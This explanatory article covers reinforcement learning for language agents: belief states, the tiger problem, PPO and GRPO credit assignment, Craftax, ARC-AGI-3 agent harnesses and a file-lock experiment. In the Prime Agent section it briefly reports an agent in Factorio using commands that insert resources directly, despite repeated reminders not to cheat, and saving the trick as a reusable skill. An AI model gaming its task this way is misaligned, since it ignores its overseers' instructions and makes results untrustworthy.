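# Reinforcement learning for agents that reason through interaction: tracking a changing world and choosing among changing actions

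## Background: beliefs, available actions and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, and a training algorithm makes the actions associated with high reward more likely. Many of the agents now in training are language models that work in a loop. The model writes text containing an action (a search query, a line of code, an instruction to open a drawer in a simulated kitchen), the environment returns text or an image, and the model acts again. One round is a turn, and the full record of one attempt at a task is a trajectory. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts typical trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns. Over that many turns, the agent has to cope with a world that it sees only in part and that its own actions keep changing.

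### States, observations and available actions

The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, whether or not the agent can see it. An observation is what the agent receives at one step, usually only part of the state. In the simulated kitchen, the state includes the contents of every closed drawer, while the observation may be only "the drawer is closed". The history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy is the rule, here a neural network, that chooses an action based on the information the agent has. Partial observability means that one observation is not enough to determine the state. For example, a kitchen with the key in the left drawer looks the same from the doorway as one with the key in the right drawer.

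The available actions also depend on the state. A is the set of all actions the agent can attempt, and A(s) is the set of available actions, those the environment will carry out in state s. "Take the key from the drawer" is always in A, but it is in A(s) only when the drawer is open and the key is inside. Opening the drawer therefore changes both the state of the kitchen and what the agent can do next. An agent that is unsure of the state is also unsure which actions are available.

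The standard mathematical model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It came out of operations research, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set it out for artificial intelligence. It has six parts:

- S, the set of states
- A, the set of actions
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
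- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s
- Ω, the set of possible observations
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. The textbook model has the same action set in every state and handles impossible actions through the transition function T. In a corridor example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent that walks into a wall stays where it was. For a software agent, the equivalent is an error message. In both cases the agent gets information from the failed attempt. For example, a robot that crashes learns that it is in a dead end.

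### The belief state

Since the agent cannot read off the state, it can keep a belief state b, which assigns a probability b(s) to every possible state given the history. After taking action a and observing o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum on the right combines the old probabilities with the effects of the action to predict the probability of each state before the agent makes its new observation. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states in which that observation was likely and less to the others, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

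The corridor has four squares in a row, with a goal on the third and three ordinary squares that look alike. Moving east works 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent west. If the agent starts with probability 1/3 on each ordinary square, moves east and does not see the goal, it should then assign the four squares probabilities of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east, still without seeing the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent has seen only ordinary squares, but it has a fairly good idea of where it is because not seeing the goal is also evidence.

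A belief state can replace the whole history, however long. T and O depend only on the current state and action, so two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for every future observation and reward, whatever the agent does next, and therefore have the same best continuation. The agent can compute its next belief from the old belief, the last action and the new observation, so it doesn't need to store the history. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. The guarantee covers only a belief that the agent computes correctly from a correct model. A simpler summary, such as the single most likely state, may not be enough because it omits the agent's uncertainty, which a lost agent needs to decide when to stop and read a map.

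An agent can also use its belief to calculate the probability that an action will work, by summing b(s) over the states in which the action is available. For example, if the states in which the drawer is open and the key is inside have a total probability of 0.7, reaching for the key has a 0.7 probability of working.

### The tiger problem

In *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994), Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman used a small puzzle to show what beliefs are for. An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. It can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Listening correctly indicates which side the tiger is on 85% of the time. In the 1998 paper, the agent receives −1 for listening, −100 for opening the tiger's door and +10 for opening the other door. Once the agent opens a door, the problem resets with the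 tiger behind a random door.

The agent begins with a belief of 0.50 for each side. If it hears the tiger on the left, its belief in "left" becomes 0.85 × 0.50 ÷ (0.85 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.50) = 0.85. A second sound from the left raises this to 0.85 × 0.85 ÷ (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15), or about 0.97, while a sound from the right instead would return it to 0.50.

With belief p that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) on average:

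| Sounds heard | Belief in "left" | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 |
| one from the left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| two from the left | about 0.97 | about +6.7 |

After one listen, the agent is 85% sure where the tiger is, but opening the other door still loses on average because the penalty for finding the tiger is ten times the reward for the prize. With one step left, listening is the best action if the agent's probability that the tiger is behind the left door is between 0.10 and 0.90. With two steps left, the optimal policy listens first whatever its belief, because opening a door would reshuffle the tiger and leave nothing useful to do with the last step. Over an unlimited run, the best rule is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. Two sounds in a row agree 74.5% of the time, so this takes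 about 2.7 listens on average. The average reward, including the penalty for listening, is about +4 per door opened, compared with −45 for guessing.

Listening always has an immediate reward of −1, and it moves neither the tiger nor the doors. It is valuable only because it helps the agent choose better a turn or two later, so a learner that considers only immediate reward will never learn to listen. Cassandra and colleagues point out that a popular shortcut, planning as if all uncertainty will vanish after the next step, also produces an agent that never acts to gain information. The POMDP treats actions that change the world and actions that inform in the same way, and most real actions do some of both. How much information is worth gathering depends on the stakes and on the quality of the sensor. If the tiger does less damage, the optimal agent listens once or not at all. If listening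 is right only 65% of the time, the agent keeps listening until it has heard the tiger five more times behind one door than behind the other.

### Why exact beliefs do not scale

An exact belief needs a probability for every state. The tiger problem has two states, but a house described by thirty independent yes-or-no facts, such as whether a drawer is open or a lamp is on, has more than a billion.

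Choosing well on the basis of a belief is harder still. A plan must specify what to do after every possible observation, so it is a tree, and the number of possible trees grows rapidly with the number of steps. With three actions and two sounds, the tiger problem has 3 one-step plans, 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and over 14 million four-step plans. An algorithm can discard most of these (only five of the 27 two-step plans are ever the best choice), but finding the optimal policy over a fixed number of steps is still PSPACE-complete in general. Computer scientists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. In 1998 Kaelbling and colleagues reported that their exact algorithm became impractical beyond roughly 15 states and 15 observations. Approximate planners, which consider only the beliefs an agent is likely to reach, have since handled domains with millions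 of states, but they still need somebody to write down T and O, which nobody can do for the web or a stranger's file system.

An agent can sometimes act well without explicit probabilities. The listen-until-two-ahead rule, for example, needs only a running count of left sounds minus right sounds. But no known formula bounds how large the best controller of this kind must be for a problem of a given size. Most language agents keep the history in the model's input. Others use written notes or recurrent memory, which is a set of numbers that the network carries from step to step. Researchers need to test in each case whether such a memory can replace a belief state.

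The designer of the tiger problem also specifies what the symbols mean. "Tiger left" is a sound heard with probability 0.85 when the tiger is on the left and 0.15 when it is on the right. Grounding is this link between words or symbols and the objects, states and actions they refer to. A language model has learned a lot about how people use the word "drawer", but this does not guarantee that "the second drawer" in its reasoning is the drawer that the environment opens on the command "open drawer 2". An agent with poor grounding can update its beliefs correctly and still choose the wrong action because it has linked those beliefs to the wrong drawer.

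### Return, advantage and PPO

Planning computes a policy from a known model. Reinforcement learning gets one from trial and error. Its target is the return, the sum of rewards from a given step on, with later rewards often discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

In many agent tasks, the environment gives only an outcome reward at the end, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so every earlier reward term is zero.

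The value V(h) is the current policy's expected return after history h. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average at that point. It equals the expected return after taking the action, minus V(h). Nearly all training of language agents uses policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions with positive advantage and lower the probability of actions with negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

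Nobody knows the true advantage, so the algorithm has to estimate it. One option is to take the return that actually followed and subtract the value. That estimate is right on average but very noisy, because it mixes the effect of one action with the luck and the choices of every later step. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, gave the compromise that most later work uses. A second network learns to estimate V, and each step gets a surprise term:

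δₜ = rₜ + γV(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)

This is the reward just received plus the change in prospects. Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, adds up the present surprise and the later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor λ as well as γ:

Advₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, the advantage estimate is just the immediate temporal-difference error, which has low noise but is directly affected by errors in V. At λ = 1, the sum equals the discounted return minus the value, so it has all the noise of the return.

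The tiger problem illustrates the difference. Suppose γ = 1, the episode ends when a door opens, and the agent follows the two-ahead rule. Its true values are then about 4.0 before any sound, 5.0 when one side leads by one, and 6.7 when it is ready to open a door. In one unlucky trajectory, the agent hears two sounds from the left, opens the right-hand door, and finds the tiger. With λ = 0, the first listen gets an advantage of 0, the second gets −1 + 6.7 − 5.0 = +0.7, and opening the door gets −106.7. With λ = 1, both listens get about −106, even though they were sensible actions. The λ = 0 estimates avoid this because they rely on an accurate value function, which rises with each sound until the door opens.

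PPO, or proximal policy optimization, adds a brake. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to reuse each batch of experience for several updates, which tends to push the policy much too far. Their algorithm tracks the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the new policy and under the old one, and maximizes the average of

min( ρ × Adv, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Adv )

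where "clip" holds the ratio within the stated limits and ε is typically 0.2. If a good action had probability 0.10, the objective stops paying for increases beyond 0.12. If a bad one had 0.10, it stops paying for cuts below 0.08. Changes in the harmful direction keep their full penalty, which is why the minimum is there. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. Without any limit the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random.

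### GRPO and the credit assignment problem

PPO for a language model usually means training a value network about as large as the model itself. That network also has little to learn from when the only reward arrives at the last token, a token being the word or word fragment that the model produces at each step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a way round this, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the group's average reward takes the place of the learned value. With G attempts and outcome rewards R₁ to R_G, attempt i gets

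Advᵢ = (Rᵢ − average of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model. It is simple and takes little compute, and according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it is fast becoming the standard for training agents.

The formula has an index for the attempt and none for the step. *PBSD* (2026) expands the GRPO gradient for an agent with many turns. Leaving the clipping aside, it is the average over attempts of

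Advᵢ × Σ over turns Σ over tokens ∇ log π(token | everything before it)

The advantage is outside both sums, so the same multiplier pushes up or down the probability of every token the agent wrote in a trajectory, across all turns.

Four agents attempt the tiger problem, with a reward of 1 for finding the prize and 0 for finding the tiger. Two of them listen until they have heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. One then finds the prize, but the other is unlucky and finds the tiger. The remaining two open a door without listening, and one of them also finds the prize. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each agent that found the prize and −1 for each that found the tiger. The update therefore reinforces listening and blind guessing equally when they lead to the prize, and discourages them equally when they lead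 to the tiger.

Credit assignment means working out how much each action contributed to the final result. Schulman and his co-authors called value functions "an elegant solution" to it in 2015, but GRPO removes the value function. Over many groups, GRPO still learns to favor listening, because listeners succeed 97% of the time and guessers half the time. However, its training signal is noisy, and the noise grows with the length of the trajectory. *DeepSeekMath* trained on answers of at most 1,024 tokens, while Zhang cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. In that setup, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

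Uniform credit may also do systematic harm. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studied a small language model trained with a multi-turn version of GRPO to solve mathematics problems using a tool. Accuracy rose and then fell below a baseline without such interaction. The model called the tool about as often as before, but a smaller share of the calls ran successfully. The paper proves that, in a group with both right and wrong answers, the total credit on tool-call tokens is negative exactly when the wrong attempts contain more such tokens per turn. In practice they often did, partly because models retry after a failed call. Even a successful call can receive negative credit because of a reasoning error three turns later. A set of changes meant to correct the negative credit raised average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 4.6 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 3.6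 for one twice the size. This is fairly convincing evidence that negative credit caused the decline, which the timing alone does not prove.

GRPO also gets no learning signal from the outcome when all attempts receive the same reward. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, even if one attempt came within a step of success. In *ProCAP*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) add that a single turn can contain both progress and an error. In their example, an agent must remove a song from every playlist. It has seen the song in two playlists but records only one, and it correctly deletes the song from that one. The deletion is progress, but the missing record will make the task fail. Methods that score individual steps try to separate such cases.

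Partial observability makes these problems worse when the record omits something that influenced the choice of action. Zhang gives a small proof. Suppose a hidden coin selects action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails, and every trial succeeds. It could be that action 1 always works and action 0 works only on tails, or that action 0 always works and action 1 works only on heads. The logs are identical in both cases, so no method that reads only the logs can tell which action is better. An agent avoids this problem if its choices depend only on the recorded history and its own random draws, but not if its log omits part of what it acted on.

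The training loss also covers only the tokens that the agent generates, and observations enter only as context. Neither PPO nor GRPO with an outcome reward directly trains the agent to predict what it will see or to hold an accurate belief about the state. Training improves the agent's tracking of the world only where better tracking changes which attempts succeed.

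## Craftax and ARC-AGI-3: state kept in a network or in written notes

An agent can use recurrent memory or written notes in place of an exact belief. Training, rather than a designer, determines what the numbers in a recurrent network's memory mean. A language model can keep its notes in words or in the variables of a program. Craftax, a survival game, is good for studying recurrent memory, and the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 are good for studying written notes.

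### Craftax

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built Craftax for research on reinforcement learning. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and descends through a dungeon. It sees only the area around it, so a ladder it passed 500 steps ago is part of the state but not of the observation. Every episode has a new map, so the agent can't rely on locations it learned in earlier episodes. The available actions depend on what the agent carries and where it stands. Mining stone requires a pickaxe, and making a pickaxe requires wood and a nearby crafting table.

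The same researchers made a simpler version, Craftax-Classic, on which PPO averaged 90% of the optimal reward after a billion steps, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The full game has 67 achievements, and the agent gets a reward the first time it unlocks each one in an episode. An episode can last 100,000 steps.

Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, reported a much stronger result on the full game. She used PPO to train a policy of 14 million parameters, with a recurrent layer called an LSTM, for 20 billion steps from random starting weights. The policy makes armor, learns to cast fireballs and fights its way down to the sixth dungeon level, two above the final boss. Its return is 162, or 71% of the maximum. (That is not 71% of the achievements, since the harder ones pay more.)

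To see why the game is hard, Cornelisse let an untrained network play 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each. It unlocked only 14 of the 67 achievements, including placing a stone in about 1% of episodes and entering the dungeon in about 0.4%. PPO therefore had no reward from which to learn the other 53. Cornelisse analyzes progress in terms of reachability, meaning how likely the current policy is to achieve something new by chance. A policy that reliably makes a pickaxe spends far more time in states where it can mine stone, so it will soon mine some by accident, and PPO can then reinforce that too.

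The 71% result reflects the combination of PPO, the LSTM, the network's size and the amount of training. The run used twenty billion steps, twenty times as many as the Craftax-Classic run, so the extra training could well explain much of the gain. Measuring how much the LSTM's memory contributed would require an otherwise identical run without it.

### How a recurrent network carries state

An LSTM, or long short-term memory, keeps two lists of numbers, the cell c and the hidden state h. At each step it combines them with the new observation:

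cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

The multiplications apply to each number in the list separately. The network computes f, i, o and g from the new observation and the previous hidden state, with learned weights. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell survives, the input gate i sets how much of the new content g goes in, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell passes into h. All three gates take values between 0 and 1. The policy and the value estimate both take h as input, and the policy uses it to choose an action.

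Suppose one number in the cell is set to 1 when the agent passes a ladder, and nothing else writes to it. With a forget gate of 0.99, the number falls to 0.37 after 100 steps and to 0.00004 after 1,000. With a gate of 0.999, it takes 1,000 steps to fall to 0.37. The cell can keep the ladder's location for a long time only if training pushes the gate very close to 1.

Training shapes this memory indirectly. If walking back to the ladder has a positive advantage, PPO uses backpropagation through time to make that action more likely, adjusting every weight that influenced it, including those that stored the ladder's location many steps earlier. Along the direct path through the cell, the training signal shrinks by the same product of forget gates as the memory. Programmers also usually cut long episodes into segments to save computer memory. The numbers in h and c pass from one segment to the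 next, but the training signal stops at the boundary. The network is therefore not directly trained to store information that matters only in a later segment, although what it learns over short gaps may still work over long ones.

### Whether the hidden state is a belief

Like the belief update, the LSTM's update takes an old summary and a new observation and returns a new summary. The network also needs its last action as an input, or some way to infer it. In the tiger problem, the exact belief in "left" is 1 ÷ (1 + (0.15/0.85)ⁿ), where n is the number of left sounds minus the number of right sounds. A network that learned to keep this count would therefore have the information needed to compute the belief.

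But reward trains a network to track only what affects its actions or its expected return. A good hidden state may therefore contain much less than the full belief. For example, it can omit the color of a lamp that never matters, which an exact belief would include.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst tested this in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022). They trained several kinds of recurrent network with Q-learning, a method that estimates the return of each action, on mazes and hill-climbing tasks small enough for them to calculate or closely approximate the true belief. Then they estimated the mutual information between the hidden states and the beliefs, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The mutual information rose during training, and networks with more of it tended to earn higher returns. When they added variables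 irrelevant to the best action, the hidden states lost information about those variables as training went on.

This is good evidence that reward alone can produce something like the useful part of a belief. It is weaker evidence about how the network uses that information, because information can be present in a hidden state without affecting the choice of action. Checking this would require altering the relevant part of the hidden state and seeing whether the action changes. In Craftax, nobody can calculate the exact belief over all possible maps, but a probe, a small model trained to read facts out of the hidden state, could test for single facts such as the direction of the last ladder.

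### Memory length and credit length

A task can require an agent to remember information for a long time without requiring it to credit actions for much later rewards, and vice versa. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Ma and colleagues, 2023) defines a length for each requirement. Memory length is how far back the agent must remember to predict or act well. Credit assignment length is how many steps of reward one must add up before the best action has a higher total than the alternatives.

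They used a T-shaped maze to separate memory length from credit length. In the passive version, the agent starts at a sign that reads "up" or "down", walks along a corridor of, say, 100 squares and turns at the end. The correct turn earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and any delay on the way brings a small immediate penalty. The memory length is about 100, because the right turn depends on the first observation. The credit length is 1. An agent that ignores the sign chooses correctly half the time, so its value at the junction is 0.5, and a correct turn immediately gets an advantage of +0.5. This makes it clear which action earned the reward. The difficulty is remembering the sign until the junction.

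In the active version, the agent starts one square to the right of the sign and has to step left to read it. That step brings no reward until the agent reaches the junction, so both lengths are now about 100. Suppose an agent reads the sign half the time, always turns correctly after reading it, and guesses otherwise. Ignoring the small penalties, its value is 1 after reading and 0.5 after not reading, so its value at the start is the average, 0.75. Reading the sign therefore has a true advantage of +0.25.

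Whether PPO detects that advantage depends on the value network. If its estimate rises from 0.75 to 1 as soon as the agent reads the sign, the step to the left gets +0.25 immediately. If the estimate stays at 0.75 until the junction, the increase comes 100 steps late, and generalized advantage estimation with λ = 0.95 multiplies the step's credit by 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. With λ = 1, the step gets the full +0.25, but so does every step along the corridor. Early in training, an agent that can't yet remember the message gains nothing by reading the sign, but it can't learn to remember the message without reading it.

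Ni and colleagues compared LSTMs, which compress the history at every step, with transformers, which access the stored history directly. Transformers solved tasks that required remembering an observation from 1,500 steps earlier, but they did not improve long-term credit assignment.

Craftax has both problems. Finding the way back to a ladder takes memory. Making armor takes almost none, since the agent can see its inventory, but the armor may help only thousands of steps later in the dungeon. Cornelisse names long-horizon planning and long-term credit assignment as Craftax's two main difficulties. A longer memory would not solve either one by itself, nor would a longer input for a language agent.

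More recent work suggests that a recurrent state can be useful even when there is nothing to remember. In *HRM-Agent*, Dang and Rawlinson (2025) trained a network of about 500,000 parameters in mazes whose doors open and close at random. The agent sees the whole maze at every step, and the network runs several rounds of internal computation before each move. One version started each move from the final state of the previous move, and another started from random numbers. In randomly generated mazes, the first version learned faster in four of five runs. Dang and Rawlinson attribute this to the network reusing earlier computation, perhaps part of a planned route, so a hidden state may contain a partial plan as well as facts about the world. Five runs are few, but the result fits the mazes, where most of a route is still good one step later.

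### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Craftax has the same rules in every episode, so a network can learn them in its weights over 20 billion steps of practice. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) removed that advantage in *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of puzzle games it designed to be unlike each other and unlike existing video games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or what counts as winning.

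The hidden part of the state therefore includes the rules. Because the games are deterministic, the belief update is simple in principle. The agent discards any candidate set of rules that predicts the next frame incorrectly. If eight candidates are equally likely and the agent can always find an action that splits them in half, three actions leave only one. An agent that presses keys without such a plan may take far longer.

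The scoring makes exploration expensive, much as the tiger problem charges for listening. If a typical successful human needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the level's score is

min(1.15, h/a)²

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the test players who finished the level. If it is 10, an agent that needs 15 actions scores 44%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a five-level game. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 47%. The benchmark score is the average over games. Official runs stop at five times the human baseline, when a level could earn at most 4%.

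The benchmark counts only actions that affect the game, so an agent can reason at length, write notes or try out a thousand moves in its own simulation without losing points. The score measures how much the agent learns from each interaction, not how much computation it uses.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The private games are harder and use largely different mechanics. At launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private set, 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.16%, a score that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists as verified.

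The strongest models have since reached or come close to a perfect score on the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026. Smaller models are still far behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5 scoring 2.82% in October. Tufa Labs won the separate competition, whose winning programs run offline, with a score of 72.56% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

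### Prime Agent and its 95.5%

A language model in such a game depends on its harness, the software that passes it observations, carries out its actions and determines what stays in its input. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a harness that gives the model several places to keep state while its weights stay fixed. The model's input, or context, holds what it can currently read. The model can also use a running Python session outside the context to store a map as a variable, write a function that predicts the next frame, or start further copies of itself. The harness keeps the full history, notes on facts, instructions and reusable code on disk.

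Information from the session or the disk affects the model's next choice only when it enters the context. If the game board is stored in a variable, the model has to print it, or run code that uses it and print the result. When the context fills up, the harness compacts it, replacing the older part of the history with a shorter summary. The original events stay on disk, so the model can look up a detail that the summary left out, whereas an LSTM can't recover information that its forget gate has erased.

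For ARC-AGI-3, Prime Agent connected the model to the game and gave it a general prompt for working autonomously, but left the strategy to the model. Karten and colleagues report that Prime Agent raised the score from 30% to 95.5%. Agentpedia, a guide to agent software, attributes the 95.5% to a run with Claude Opus 5 on the public games. It also mentions a median run at 95.24%, so the result does not depend on one lucky run.

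The 30% matches ARC Prize's verified score for Opus 5. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper excludes public-set scores from the official leaderboard, so that figure most likely comes from the harder semi-private games. If so, the jump from 30% to 95.5% reflects both different software and easier games. Karten and colleagues used the published scores because their own runs with the model makers' harnesses scored lower, and they write that the published scores do not "isolate a causal harness effect".

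ARC Prize lists results like this on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The ARC-AGI-3 entries there are self-reported scores on a public set of games, and ARC Prize does not normally verify them. It has good reason to keep them separate, because a system can score well on the public games without understanding them. ARC Prize itself released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Nothing suggests that Prime Agent did this, but a public score can't rule out that knowledge of the games helped during a system's development.

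### What the model, its training and the software contribute

The clearest evidence about the effect of software comes from tests that change the harness with the same model and games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports such a test on the semi-private set. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it grows long.

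| Reasoning effort | Notes chosen by the model | Reasoning preserved, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The weights are the same in both columns, so the difference of 36 to 81 points comes from how the harness carries information between turns. With notes alone, more reasoning per turn mostly helps, although "none" oddly beats "low". With the reasoning preserved, the reasoning setting hardly affects the score. On games that the model solved both ways, the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens. Retaining reasoning and enabling compaction also tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Faisal says that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% score also came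 with a provider adapter.

Astra invented a compact shorthand for its notes, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Each such entry records one definite state, with no probabilities. That would be dangerous in the tiger problem, but it works in a deterministic game once the agent has found the rules. In a different test, where Astra could run code, it wrote a program for one maze game to check its predictions against what it observed. This check serves the same purpose as the correction step in a belief update, because a failed prediction means that either the recorded position or the supposed rule is wrong.

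A better model also raises scores substantially, even with little supporting software. Under ARC Prize's minimal interface, OpenAI's models went from 0.20% in March to 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra. Prime Agent's results also depended on its model, with stronger configurations improving over long runs while others leveled off early. A harness that works on one game may do nothing on the next. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes researchers who built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game with such a harness, but scored 0% on another with or without it. NVIDIA credits system design for the increase from 30% to 100% that Opus 5 achieved with NVIDIA's agent system. That claim is plausible given the Astra test, but it needs a comparison on identical games.

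The contribution of training is harder to isolate. A laboratory can generate any number of similar games and train on them, and no one can tell from the final score whether the model improved this way or through a general gain in ability. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something similar happened with its two earlier benchmarks, noting that Gemini 3 used their standard numbering of colors in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. Training also affects how well a model uses a harness. In a separate test on speeding up the training of a small language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro ran about six times as many side experiments per training run in Prime Agent as in Claude Code. Karten and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek had been trained with a similar code session. The final results of that test hardly depended on the harness, so the large software effect in ARC-AGI-3 does not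 carry over to every long task.

Written state can preserve bad habits as easily as good ones. In Prime Agent, an agent playing the factory-building game Factorio found commands that put resources directly into its machines. It used them despite repeated reminders not to cheat, then saved the trick as a reusable skill. A person can find and delete such an entry, but removing a habit stored in an LSTM's weights is much harder.

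The Astra test does not show why scores were higher with preserved reasoning. That reasoning contains facts that the notes omitted and conclusions that the model would otherwise have to work out again every turn. Either could explain the higher scores, and the test cannot separate their effects because the adapter supplies both.

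## The file-lock experiment: remembering a changing state or working it out again

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) introduces a small file-system task to test whether a model needs its old conclusions or can work them out again.

### The task and one episode

An agent operates a file system with three log files and a file called report.txt. Each file is in /logs or /archive, and each is locked or unlocked. The agent must move every unlocked log file to /archive, never touch a locked file, and leave report.txt locked at the end. It has eight turns, with one command per turn. The agent sees at the start which files are locked. Three times during the episode (after commands 2, 4 and 6), a background job picks a file at random and toggles its lock, from locked to unlocked or the reverse. The agent learns which file, but not whether it is now locked.

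A locked file can't be moved, so toggling a lock can change which actions are available. The agent can use a turn on the command "stat", which reports one file's lock, much as the agent in the tiger problem can give up some reward to listen. But it never needs to, because a file's current lock is the last value stated, flipped once for every toggle since, and so differs from that value only if the number of toggles is odd. The exact belief about the locks therefore gives probability 1 to a single combination, and the only difficulty is keeping track of the stated values and toggles.

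In one episode that Mouseli and Moayedi print in full, alpha.log starts unlocked and the other three files start locked. The agent goes to /logs, lists its contents and finds only beta.log and gamma.log, so alpha.log is already in the archive and there is nothing to move yet. The job then toggles gamma.log, which unlocks it, and the agent checks it with "stat" and moves it. The same happens with beta.log. The job then toggles beta.log again, which locks it, but it is already in the archive. The agent checks it once more and finishes successfully.

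This agent wrote no reasoning, and it could have worked out the results of all three of its checks from the history. An agent that trusted the opening list would have left both files in /logs. If the job had toggled beta.log twice before the move, an agent that noticed only the latest toggle would have tried to move a locked file.

### Reasoning now and reasoning kept

Mouseli and Moayedi ran two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each can reason before a command or answer directly, using the same weights. They independently varied whether the model reasoned on the current turn and how much of its earlier text stayed in the prompt. The prompt always included all observations and executed commands, so the agent had the evidence it needed.

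The violation rate is the share of attempts to move or delete a file that were aimed at a locked one, counting only attempts that would have worked on an unlocked file:

| What the agent writes and keeps | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Reasoning every turn, only commands kept | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Reasoning every turn, short replies also kept | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
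| Reasoning every turn, everything kept | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

The effect of generating reasoning is the first row minus the second, and the effect of retaining it is the second row minus the last. For Qwen3-8B in eight turns, generating reasoning cut violations by 20.9 percentage points, while retaining it cut them by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, generating reasoning cut violations by 10.4 points and retaining it by 1.4. These estimates are less precise, and the data are compatible with a retention effect up to 44% as large as the generation effect, compared with 7.6% for Qwen3-8B.

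In the sixteen-turn episodes, which have seven toggles, retention did help, by 2.8 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.1). Mouseli and Moayedi did not test why, but a plausible reason is that retention reduces the number of updates the agent has to make. An agent that can read its last conclusion needs only seven, while one that starts afresh every turn has to replay all the toggles so far, which adds up to 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28. Keeping the short replies alone did not help, so the full reasoning presumably contained something the replies left out.

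The violation count also understates how much keeping its reasoning in the prompt helped Qwen3.5-9B. The model completed the whole task in 53% of episodes when only its commands stayed in the prompt and in 65% when its reasoning stayed too. With its reasoning kept, it also locked report.txt more often, even though every prompt repeated the instruction to do so.

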